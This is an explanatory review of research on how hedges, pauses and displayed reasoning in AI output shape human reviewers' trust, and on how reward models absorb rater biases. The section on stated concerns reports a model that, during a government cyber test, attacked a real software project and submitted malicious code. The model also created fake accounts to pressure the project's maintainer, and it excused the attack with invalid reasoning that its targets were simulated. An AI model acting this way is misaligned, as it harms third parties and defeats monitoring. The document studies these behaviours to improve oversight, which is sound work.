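Visible hesitation includes a "wait" in displayed reasoning, an "um" in a synthetic voice or a long pause before a reply. It could lead people to check the answer, because the model seems unsure, or to trust it more, because the model seems to have checked it already.

Participants in the experiments below were online workers and university volunteers, not safety raters. They judged moral verdicts, job candidates, puzzles and a voice that named household objects.

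### Doubt inside an explanation

The experiment by Park and colleagues, described earlier, is the most direct test of doubt within displayed reasoning. Participants read AI explanations of moral verdicts. The planted flaws were a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the explanation contained "a factual or logical error", and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

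The table shows how many participants reported an error. The reference is the majority's moral judgment, as recorded in the dataset.

| Explanation | Verdict matched the reference | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported more errors in every kind of explanation, including sound ones, when the verdict went against the majority view. With the three flaws weighted equally, d′ (the ability to tell flawed explanations from sound ones) was about 1.6 when the verdict matched the majority view and 1.1 when it contradicted it. The threshold for reporting an error, c, fell from about 0.93 to 0.05. Verdicts that participants were likely to reject therefore made them much more willing to report errors without improving their ability to tell flawed explanations from sound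 ones.

Tone had a smaller effect. The rates given earlier for each tone come from the paper's 2026 revision and differ from those in the 2025 version. The 2025 figures here are averages of the published rates for the two kinds of verdict.

| Wording | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Neutral | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Confident | 41.6% | 40.5% |

Confident wording has the lowest reporting rate in both versions, but hedged wording has the highest rate in one and neutral wording in the other. If the groups were equal, about 267 people read each wording, so the gap of one to three points between hedged and neutral wording could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that confidence discourages people from reporting errors, but not that hedging encourages them to. Even the evidence about confidence isn't overwhelming, because the 6.5-point gap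 between neutral and confident wording in the revision would not be statistically significant on the raw percentages alone. In Park and colleagues' regressions, however, confident wording was one of the strongest predictors of misplaced trust.

The neutral explanations also contained hedges, such as "likely" and "probably". The experiment therefore compared strong hedging, mild hedging and confidence. A few mild hedges may prompt about as much scrutiny as many strong ones.

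The error-reporting rates for the three tones seem to include sound explanations. They average 46%, close to the 47% average for sound and flawed explanations together, while participants reported errors in 57.5% of flawed explanations on average. We therefore can't tell from these rates whether confident wording made people worse at spotting flaws or just less willing to report them.

Even separate rates for flawed and sound explanations in each tone probably wouldn't settle the question. Suppose that people reading neutral wording flagged 57.5% of flawed explanations and 15.5% of sound ones, the averages for the whole experiment. There are two simple ways to get from there to the 40.5% for confident wording:

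| What confident wording changed | Flawed explanations flagged | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | 50% | 11.5% |
| Only the detection of flaws | 49% | 15.5% |

The false alarm rates expected under the two hypotheses differ by only four percentage points. With about 67 people reading sound explanations in each tone, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. A study would need many more sound explanations to tell the hypotheses apart.

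Tone hardly changed how much people said they trusted the system. Stated trust mostly followed agreement with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82), so people seem to have trusted the system when they liked its conclusion. This made missing steps the most dangerous flaw. When the verdict matched the reference, 42% of the people who read an explanation with a missing step failed to notice the gap and also reported high agreement or trust. Confident wording lowered detection of missing steps by up to ten points, the largest drop for any flaw.

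Telling a reviewer what to look for may help more than any change in tone. Park and colleagues gave a model judge the same general question they had asked participants, and it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they added definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79%, and its false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20%. When they told it to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The researchers didn't test these instructions on people.

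### Watching a model reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some chatbots show users these steps or a summary of them. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing this reasoning affects people's decisions. They had 752 online participants play hiring managers and decide on 40 candidates each. Participants made each decision alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again, earning $0.075 for every correct decision.

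For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, one saw a brief version, and one saw an extensive version.

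| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once the participant knew more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. They had already made their own decision, so they weren't just using the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate.

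Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning leads people to trust an AI too much and neglect their own knowledge. Their evidence on agreement is strong. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they measure improvement from the first 20 candidates to the last 20. Displayed reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20, where the AI was a better judge than they were, so they may have improved less partly because they started higher.

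The experiment is only indirect evidence about hesitation. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning naturally contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which might make readers warier. But they showed participants a streamlined version of the reasoning and didn't vary how hesitant it sounded. The extensive version followed three lines of reasoning that all ended in the same recommendation, while the brief version contained only the first. Seeing a model reach the same conclusion several times would reassure most people, but reading "Wait, that's wrong" might affect them differently.

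In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to examine DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on three questions, with its self-checks left in, either as raw text or as an interactive diagram. Some participants said that repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the model more. Most of the others reported the opposite, that they trusted the answer because they understood how the model had reached it.

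These are comments from a few people, so they don't show which reaction is more common among users. The trusting participants may also have been responding to the diagrams, which made the reasoning easier to follow, rather than to the hesitations. But the comments suggest that the same "wait" can make some people trust the output more and others trust it less. An experiment that reported only the average change in trust could therefore find no effect even if many people had reacted strongly.

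### Spoken fillers and slow answers

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, review research showing that people in conversation hesitate more when they introduce complex ideas, and that listeners take hesitation as a sign that something unfamiliar or hard to name is coming. The researchers therefore expected users to think less of a voice agent that hesitated.

The analysis covered 56 English speakers in Ireland, who took turns with a voice agent naming and picking out pictures on a grid. The agent's speech was prerecorded in a synthetic voice. It named objects fluently for 30 participants and began with "uh" or "um" for the other 26. Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability before and after the task.

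The two groups gave similar ratings beforehand. Afterwards, the fluent agent's rating had fallen significantly while the hesitant agent's had hardly changed, so the hesitant agent seemed more competent. The 1989 experiment described earlier found the opposite effect, with any amount of "uh" and "um" lowering students' ratings of an instructor.

Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited the task, because neither partner could see the whole grid and some uncertainty was natural. Ratings of human-likeness didn't differ significantly between the agents, so they don't support another possible explanation, that people prefer machines that sound human. However, an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference.

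The result doesn't show that the hesitations misled anyone. Participants never found out whether their choices were right, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants checked what the agent told them. But the "ums" were scripted and didn't depend on how hard an object was to name. If a scripted "um" can protect a machine's reputation for competence, developers could use it to gain trust that the system hasn't earned. Jacka and colleagues raise this concern about healthcare, education and finance. Raters who listen to audio may also be responding to a feature of the voice that is unrelated to the answer.

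A pause before an answer is even more ambiguous, because it could suggest that the system is working carefully or that it is having trouble. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment provides a rough test. They displayed the AI's reasoning word by word, at 20 words a second, to imitate deliberation, so people who saw the extensive version generally waited longer for it to finish than people who saw the brief one. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often. But the people who waited longer also had more to read, and the effects of waiting and reading could have cancelled out. A better test would show everyone the same answer and vary only the delay before it.

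### Is hesitation a sign of error?

Whether people should check a hesitant answer depends on what the model's hesitation means. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using two small models that answer questions about images. One was Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, and the other was a version of it trained further to state its confidence accurately.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the general model's responses and 57.2% of the specially trained model's. Of the responses with at least one such phrase, 45% from the general model and 38% from the specially trained model had five or more.

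They then tested whether each hesitation lowered the model's confidence. They cut off the reasoning just before the hesitation and again at the end of the sentence, kept the final answer the same, and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10 at both points. Because a model assigns a probability to every possible rating, they could calculate an average on a scale from 0 to 1:

expected confidence = sum over all ratings c of (c / 10) × P(c)

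The two values differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the general model and 49% for the specially trained one. Neither model's confidence fell systematically after it hesitated. In one case, the general model interrupted itself six times, gave a wrong answer, and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

This could mean that the hesitations are uninformative, or that the ratings are. Yang and colleagues found other evidence against the ratings. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three-quarters of the reasoning from the model, then rose when they hid all of it, so the ratings seem to depend little on the reasoning. The word "wait" might still predict errors that the ratings don't. The comparison shows only that a model's hesitations and ratings often differ, so a reviewer who sees both shouldn't treat them as confirming each other.

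The frequency of hesitation also limits how much it can reveal. By Bayes' rule:

P(wrong | hesitant) = P(hesitant | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(hesitant)

Suppose a model hesitates in 57.2% of its responses, like the specially trained one, and gives wrong answers 20% of the time (an invented figure). Even if it hesitated in every wrong answer, only 35% of its hesitant answers would be wrong (0.20 / 0.572). If it hesitated in 70% of wrong answers and 54% of right ones, 24% of its hesitant answers would be wrong, barely above the 20% for all its answers. Hesitation would be far more informative in a model with the same error rate that hesitated in 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, since two-thirds of its hesitant answers would be wrong.

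Reasoning models may also recheck their work out of habit. One question in Felder and colleagues' study asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on this question, and 88% on a question about the dates of a medieval war. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three problems before it began checking and refining. A reviewer who judged difficulty by the amount of rechecking would overestimate how hard the model found simple arithmetic.

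### When a model says an action would be harmful

A model can also express doubt about whether it should do something. This kind of hesitation is more directly relevant to safety, because a reviewer might take a stated concern as evidence that the model won't do it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a serious case in which a model's behavior did not match its stated concern. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst incident, the model instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

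Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. The nine-in-43 rate therefore doesn't indicate how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

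Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations and asked the model directly about the situations it faced. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

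The model's ability to identify the harm didn't reliably stop it from acting. The result is weaker evidence about concerns that a model raises unprompted during a task. A direct question draws attention to the harm in a way that the task may not, and a model that raises the harm unprompted might be more likely to stop. To test this, researchers would need to compare how often the model attacked after raising a concern with how often it attacked without raising one.

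The model's reasoning during the task could also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Someone skimming the reasoning could mistake a passage about whether the targets are real for conscientiousness, even though it serves to excuse the attack. The researchers warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nobody real was involved.

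### What a reviewer can infer

A doubt that names a specific claim is more useful to a reviewer than a vague one. If a model's reasoning about a blocked drain includes "wait, does vinegar react with bleach?", the reviewer knows what to look up, whereas "wait, let me reconsider" gives them nothing to check. A specific doubt is worth following up even if the model hesitates constantly, because the reviewer can settle the question without knowing how often the model's doubts are justified.

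If the model raises the question about vinegar, never resolves it, and then recommends the mixture without a warning, the final answer sounds more certain than the reasoning behind it, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell. If the reasoning does resolve the doubt, the reviewer should also check how, since Mythos 5 used invalid arguments to resolve its doubt about whether its targets were real.

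A model that states a concern about harm and then provides the harmful instructions or carries out the attack shouldn't get a better safety label for the concern. The concern is evidence that the model can recognize the harm, which makes it less likely that the model simply missed it.

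## Is the wording to blame, or deference to machines?

A reviewer might accept the bleach advice no matter how the chatbot words it, simply because a computer gave it. If people accept most AI outputs by default, adding or removing hedges will do little to improve their judgment.

The participants in the experiments below checked emissions figures, puzzle moves and medical answers. None of them made safety judgments, but the experiments help separate the effect of an AI's wording from people's general readiness to go along with the AI.

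### Following wrong advice and missing silent failures

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when someone mixes bleach and vinegar because a chatbot recommended it. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a moderator overlooks a harmful answer that a safety filter didn't flag.

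In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey link automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and explain both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Hosking and colleagues' hurried crowdworkers were in a somewhat similar position. If limited attention is the main constraint, a hedge can help only readers who have attention to spare.

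Wording and deference may also be hard to separate. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, people try less hard to think of alternatives and are more likely to accept it uncritically. If so, fluent, coherent writing would encourage deference even without confident wording.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against blaming complacency for every such error. They argue that many result from the complex ways people make decisions under uncertainty, and depend on the case, the person's skills and the design of the system. For example, a reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right may accept it because the machine has usually been right. That can be a sensible policy, even though it sometimes fails.

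Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how much wording matters. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were about 32 percentage points less accurate than people who had no AI. First-person hedges prevented a little under half of that loss, and impersonal hedges prevented less than a quarter. Most of the loss in this experiment remained even with hedging, though better-placed hedges might prevent more of it.

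### Checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how people review an AI's work when its wording is plain throughout. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

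The researchers varied three features of the task. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. Half saw three wrong figures at the start, while the others saw three correct ones. Half were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The scores covered the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

People rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't suffer: it was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, rather than worse at telling good figures from bad ones.

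Neither the bonus nor the opening figures made a meaningful difference. Three wrong figures in a row may not have made people warier because participants apparently had to notice the errors themselves. Even people who know that AI makes mistakes don't always trust it less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 language model users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About half said that encountering false but plausible answers had left their trust unchanged. These are self-reports, though, and some of those people may have been skeptical from the start.

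Attitudes to AI mattered more in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Participants who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues conclude that skeptics detected errors more reliably. But because four of the seven figures were wrong, anyone who rejected more figures would tend to score higher, so the skeptics may just have been more willing to reject figures. Either way, the wording can't explain the difference, because participants responded differently to the same plain wording.

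Participants didn't defer to the AI on everything. They caught 82% of the errors that involved mistyped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. On one table, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, and people who deferred blindly would have accepted it, but only 21% of participants did.

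Whether people could verify a suggestion themselves therefore had a large effect on whether they accepted it. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to deference and how many to the difficulty of the task.

### Hedges on a puzzle partner's mistakes

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested wording and evidence in the same experiment. It used recordings of a game in which an AI assembled a puzzle from a person's instructions. The person could see the finished pattern but not the AI's 24 pieces, so an instruction to place "the pink piece" might apply to several of them.

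In the study, 210 people in the UK read the recordings and took the instructor's role. After each of the AI's moves, they estimated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the right piece, then decided whether to proceed, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions. In the table, accepting a move means choosing to proceed. The values of d′ (the ability to tell wrong moves from correct ones) and c (the threshold for rejecting a move) are calculated from the published averages.

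| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves | d′ | c | Smoothness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.79 | 4.08 |
| Message and a description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 3.38 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 3.29 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own doubt | 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3.33 |
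| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 30% | 65% | 0.90 | −0.07 | 3.00 |

People who saw only the original message accepted wrong moves as often as correct ones. They had almost nothing to judge by, because the message often just repeated the instruction. They could have asked for an explanation, but they usually assumed that the AI had succeeded. This is good evidence that people accept by default.

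The default wasn't hard to change. A precise description of the piece, with no expression of doubt, lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because people could compare the description with the instruction. Adding accurate hedges lowered it by another 21 points. In this task, better evidence and better wording helped about equally, and together they worked about as well as letting people see the board.

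These hedges were unrealistically accurate, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged about half of them, but none of the correct ones. People accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant.

For a version that a real system could use, the researchers had the model assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces. They then measured how widely it had spread those probabilities:

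entropy = −sum over all pieces i of p(i) × ln p(i)

Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one piece and about 3.18 if it assigns equal probability to all 24. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even split among four pieces.

This made the hedges almost uninformative, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The two groups that saw hedges were about equally ready to reject a move (c was 0.14 and 0.13). But they differed in how well they could tell wrong moves from right ones: d′ was 0.98 when the hedges appeared only on wrong moves and 0.25 when they followed the model's own uncertainty. A developer who measured only whether hedges made people more cautious would have considered the two versions equally good.

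Further tests help explain why the model's uncertainty was a poor guide. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 vaguer instructions, both errors and entropy rose. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose sharply but entropy hardly changed. The model often chose a look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had placed in the right piece. A model's uncertainty can therefore be a sign that a request is unclear, but it may not rise when the model mistakes one thing for another.

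### When no hedge looks like approval

Once reviewers learn that an AI hedges when it is unsure, they may take an unhedged output as one that needs no checking. If they are wrong, they make an omission error. How much reassurance they should take from a missing hedge depends on how often the model hedges its mistakes:

P(wrong | no hedge) = P(no hedge | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(no hedge)

In one set of tests on the puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the wrong piece in 47% of its moves. A rule that hedged the more uncertain half of its moves would have hedged 57% of the wrong moves and 46% of the correct ones. About 41% of the unhedged moves would have been wrong, so a missing hedge should have reassured a reviewer only slightly.

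People in the human experiment may have been too reassured by the absence of a hedge. When hedges tracked the model's own uncertainty, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 56% among people who saw no hedges at all. This rise is not statistically significant, and neither is a larger change in the same group, a 16-point fall in acceptance of the wrong moves that did carry a hedge (p = 0.22).

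The group with perfectly accurate hedges showed the opposite pattern, accepting 37% of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 51% among people who saw only descriptions. Seeing some accurate hedges may have led people to read all the descriptions more carefully, much as random hedges seemed to prompt Kim and colleagues' participants to check. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people treat a missing hedge as approval.

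The effect might still develop with experience. In Zhou and colleagues' game, players learned to rely on nearly every confidently worded answer. This was justified because the wording was never misleading. But if reviewers learned to trust a real model's wording just as much, they would miss nearly every error it failed to hedge. Better hedging could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

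Some tools make the approval explicit. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each reply, a second AI model, by default from a different company, looked for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. The extension then showed a small label under the reply, indicating either that it had detected issues or that it had detected none.

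Nearly all the participants reported becoming more aware of the harms AI could cause, but this didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behavior. The banners about overly agreeable chatbots, described earlier, similarly changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

A label stating that a tool found no problems could reassure people more than a missing hedge does, because it implies that the reply has been checked. But the tool is a second model, which can also make mistakes. Researchers could test whether such labels make people less careful by showing the same faulty reply with and without the label and comparing how often people check it.

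### Doubt shown by word, by step or by answer

An AI can express doubt about a whole answer or only part of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that the more specific kind can backfire, even though it tells people where to look. In the study, 192 people in the US, most of them with degrees, answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with help from an AI that got half of the questions wrong. Participants could also follow links in the answers or search the web.

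One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. Another saw a single bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer. A third saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in darker red. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.

Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose for both right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%), so the shading seems to have made people more willing to accept answers rather than better at judging them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Perhaps a few dark words made the rest of the answer look safe, which would be a smaller version of the missing-hedge effect.

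The diagram led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Yet they agreed with the AI no more often and were less confident in their own answers. The researchers think people used the diagram in place of outside sources. One participant who saw the diagram said they didn't check because the tool had already summarized the key information.

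By contrast, the first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have prompted people to search. Both the hedge and the diagram convey doubt, but "I'm not sure" leaves the reader to resolve it, while a diagram of weighted arguments looks like a finished assessment.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in form. They used numbers, colors and graphics rather than hedging words, so hedging in ordinary sentences might have different effects. No display changed accuracy significantly, so less checking did no measurable harm, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking helped little. One participant who reported carefully verifying information on the web still got half the questions wrong. Discouraging people from searching could do much more damage when a quick search would expose the error, as it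 would for bleach and vinegar.

### Approving actions, auditing samples and judging debates

People can oversee AI systems by approving an agent's actions before it carries them out, auditing a sample of its outputs afterwards, or judging a debate in which two models argue for opposing answers. None of these experiments tested such oversight directly, so any conclusions about it are inferences from their results.

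An approval system can unintentionally raise the threshold for rejecting an action. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, Beck and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will let more bad actions through. The puzzle experiment suggests that the request for approval should also describe exactly what the agent will do. A reviewer can check "Delete the 214 files in this folder" but mostly has to take "clean up the workspace" on trust. A precise description helps even if the model hasn't detected its own mistake.

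A company might save effort by having people review only the actions that a model hedges. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and hedges 60% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented but close to those for the puzzle. Reviewers would check 4,515 actions, including 60 harmful ones. If they checked the same number at random, they would see about 45 harmful ones. The hedging is therefore useful for choosing what to review, but 40 harmful actions would go ahead without review.

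A model's hedge can safely add an output to the review queue, but the lack of one usually shouldn't exempt an output from review. Exempting unhedged outputs could be reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse and random checks have shown that these outputs are rarely wrong. It is a bad idea if training has rewarded the model for getting its actions approved, since the model could avoid review by leaving out the hedge.

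Random checks are necessary because reviewing only hedged outputs can't reveal how many errors the model fails to hedge. In the example, about 0.7% of the unhedged actions are harmful. A random sample of 300 would contain about two on average, and at least one nearly nine times in ten. If reviewers found none, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, assuming the reviewers could recognize harm. For actions that could cause a catastrophe, a 1% rate would be far too high, so the company would need a much larger sample or a review of every action.

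When two models debate, deference to machines can't tell the judge which one to believe, so wording may have more influence than it does over a single answer. A debater that admits a warranted doubt could lose to one that hides it, and a claim that neither side challenges could pass as settled even if both models make the same mistake. The judge may do better to check each debater's objections to the other's case than to rely on what it admits about its own, because a debater has no reason to hide its opponent's weaknesses.

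How smooth a review feels is a poor measure of its quality, whatever form the review takes. In the puzzle experiment, people who rated the interaction smoothest accepted 78% of the wrong moves, while those who rated it least smooth accepted 30%. This makes sense when most of the moves are wrong, because noticing mistakes makes the interaction feel less smooth. The smoothness ratings also barely differed between the two groups that saw hedges (3.29 and 3.33), although one group was much better at telling wrong moves from correct ones.

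A company that chose its review system by asking reviewers which felt smoothest could therefore end up with the one in which they missed the most errors. The company would learn more by mixing in outputs it already knew to be good or bad, then counting how many bad ones the reviewers caught and how many good ones they rejected.

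## What reward models learn from biased ratings

Developers use thousands of ratings in RLHF, so a slight bias shared by many raters could, in theory, become a strong habit in the model. If raters slightly dislike hedges, the model could learn to leave them out, and if they slightly favor apologies when rating safety, it could learn to apologize constantly. In experiments, the effect is not always as strong as the theory predicts.

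### How a bias enters the reward

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard quantity that training minimizes:

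loss = −average of log P(rater prefers the chosen answer)

Suppose that raters respond to an answer's quality, q, but also add an amount b whenever the answer contains a hedge. Then:

P(rater prefers the hedged answer) = logistic(q(hedged) − q(plain) + b)

The scores that best fit these choices are q for a plain answer and q + b for a hedged one, so the reward now contains the bias. More ratings from the same kind of rater will make the estimate of b more precise but won't remove the bias.

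The reward model also can't identify b as a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data can leave an irrelevant feature indistinguishable from a relevant one. The preference datasets described earlier therefore can't show whether raters disliked hedges or noticed errors.

### From 30% to 5%

Suppose that raters choose a hedged answer 45% of the time over an equally good plain one. The two values of q cancel, which leaves:

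b = ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20

During RLHF, developers usually penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and multiply it by a number, β. The model that earns the most reward after this penalty follows a simple rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

For two answers that differ only in the hedge, everything but b cancels:

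new odds of hedging = old odds × exp(b / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of hedging fall to exp(−2), or about 0.135, times their original value. A model that hedged 30% of the time would go from odds of 0.43 to 0.058, and so hedge about 5% of the time. If raters instead chose an apologetic answer as safer 55% of the time, b would be about +0.20, and a model that apologized in 30% of its answers would end up apologizing in about 76%.

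The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Hedging rate, from 30% | Apology rate, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 0.002% | 99.99% |

These figures hold if every rater has the same bias on every prompt, the reward model learns it exactly, training continues until the model reaches the best possible trade-off, and the answers are equally good. If a hedge made an answer better by 0.5, the bias would only reduce that advantage to 0.3, and with β at 0.1 the model would hedge about 90% of the time instead of 98%. The bias therefore matters most when raters see little other difference between two answers.

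Rewarding apologies could make a model more apologetic and also more likely to refuse harmless requests, because refusals contain more apologies than other answers do. If 80% of a model's refusals and 5% of its other answers contained an apology (invented figures), a b of +0.20 would multiply the odds of refusing by about 4.6, even if raters were otherwise indifferent between refusing and answering.

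### The penalty in an older reward model

Zhou and colleagues tested an open-source reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on the four preference datasets described earlier. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". They used 30 common openings in 183 question-and-reply pairs. The last column shows how often people relied on each kind of opening in the earlier trivia experiment.

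| Opening | Average reward | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain openings and strengtheners almost alike, but the reward model scored plain openings more than three points higher. The reward model therefore favored answers with no comment on confidence, rather than answers with confident words.

The penalty for hedging looks far too large to come from the ratings alone. A gap of 5.9 points implies that a plain answer would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, but hedged texts lost only slightly more often than they won in the training data. The test may explain the difference, because it scored openings with no answer after them, which are unlike most of what the reward model saw in training. The scores are therefore good evidence of which wording the model favored, but poor evidence of how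 strongly it did so.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, they tested a base model, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that had also gone through RLHF. The first two produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF version did the reverse. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but those comparisons are less informative because the later versions had received both fine-tuning and RLHF.

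Strengtheners became more common even though the reward model preferred plain statements. Most of the prompts in this comparison asked models to express their certainty, which discouraged plain answers. Of the two remaining options, the reward model scored strengtheners 2.7 points higher. This could explain the increase in GPT-3, but OpenAI may have used a very different reward model.

### Stated confidence

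Leng and colleagues found a similar bias when answers came with a confidence score. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, even if the dataset had marked that answer as the worse of its pair.

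One of their remedies was to train the reward model further on four versions of each pair. It learned to score the better answer higher when it came with high confidence, and the worse answer higher when it came with low confidence. The other remedy left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during RLHF:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward with the confidence line removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. High confidence adds a bonus when an answer scores above the recent average and a penalty when it scores below. Neither remedy needs an answer key, but both treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct, so bias in the original ratings could still affect which answers the model learns to be confident about.

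The second remedy reduced calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For Llama 3 8B answering common-sense questions directly, this error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF and 0.05 with the adjusted reward, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. However, the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.58 in both cases, so the model had mostly become less confident in right and wrong answers alike.

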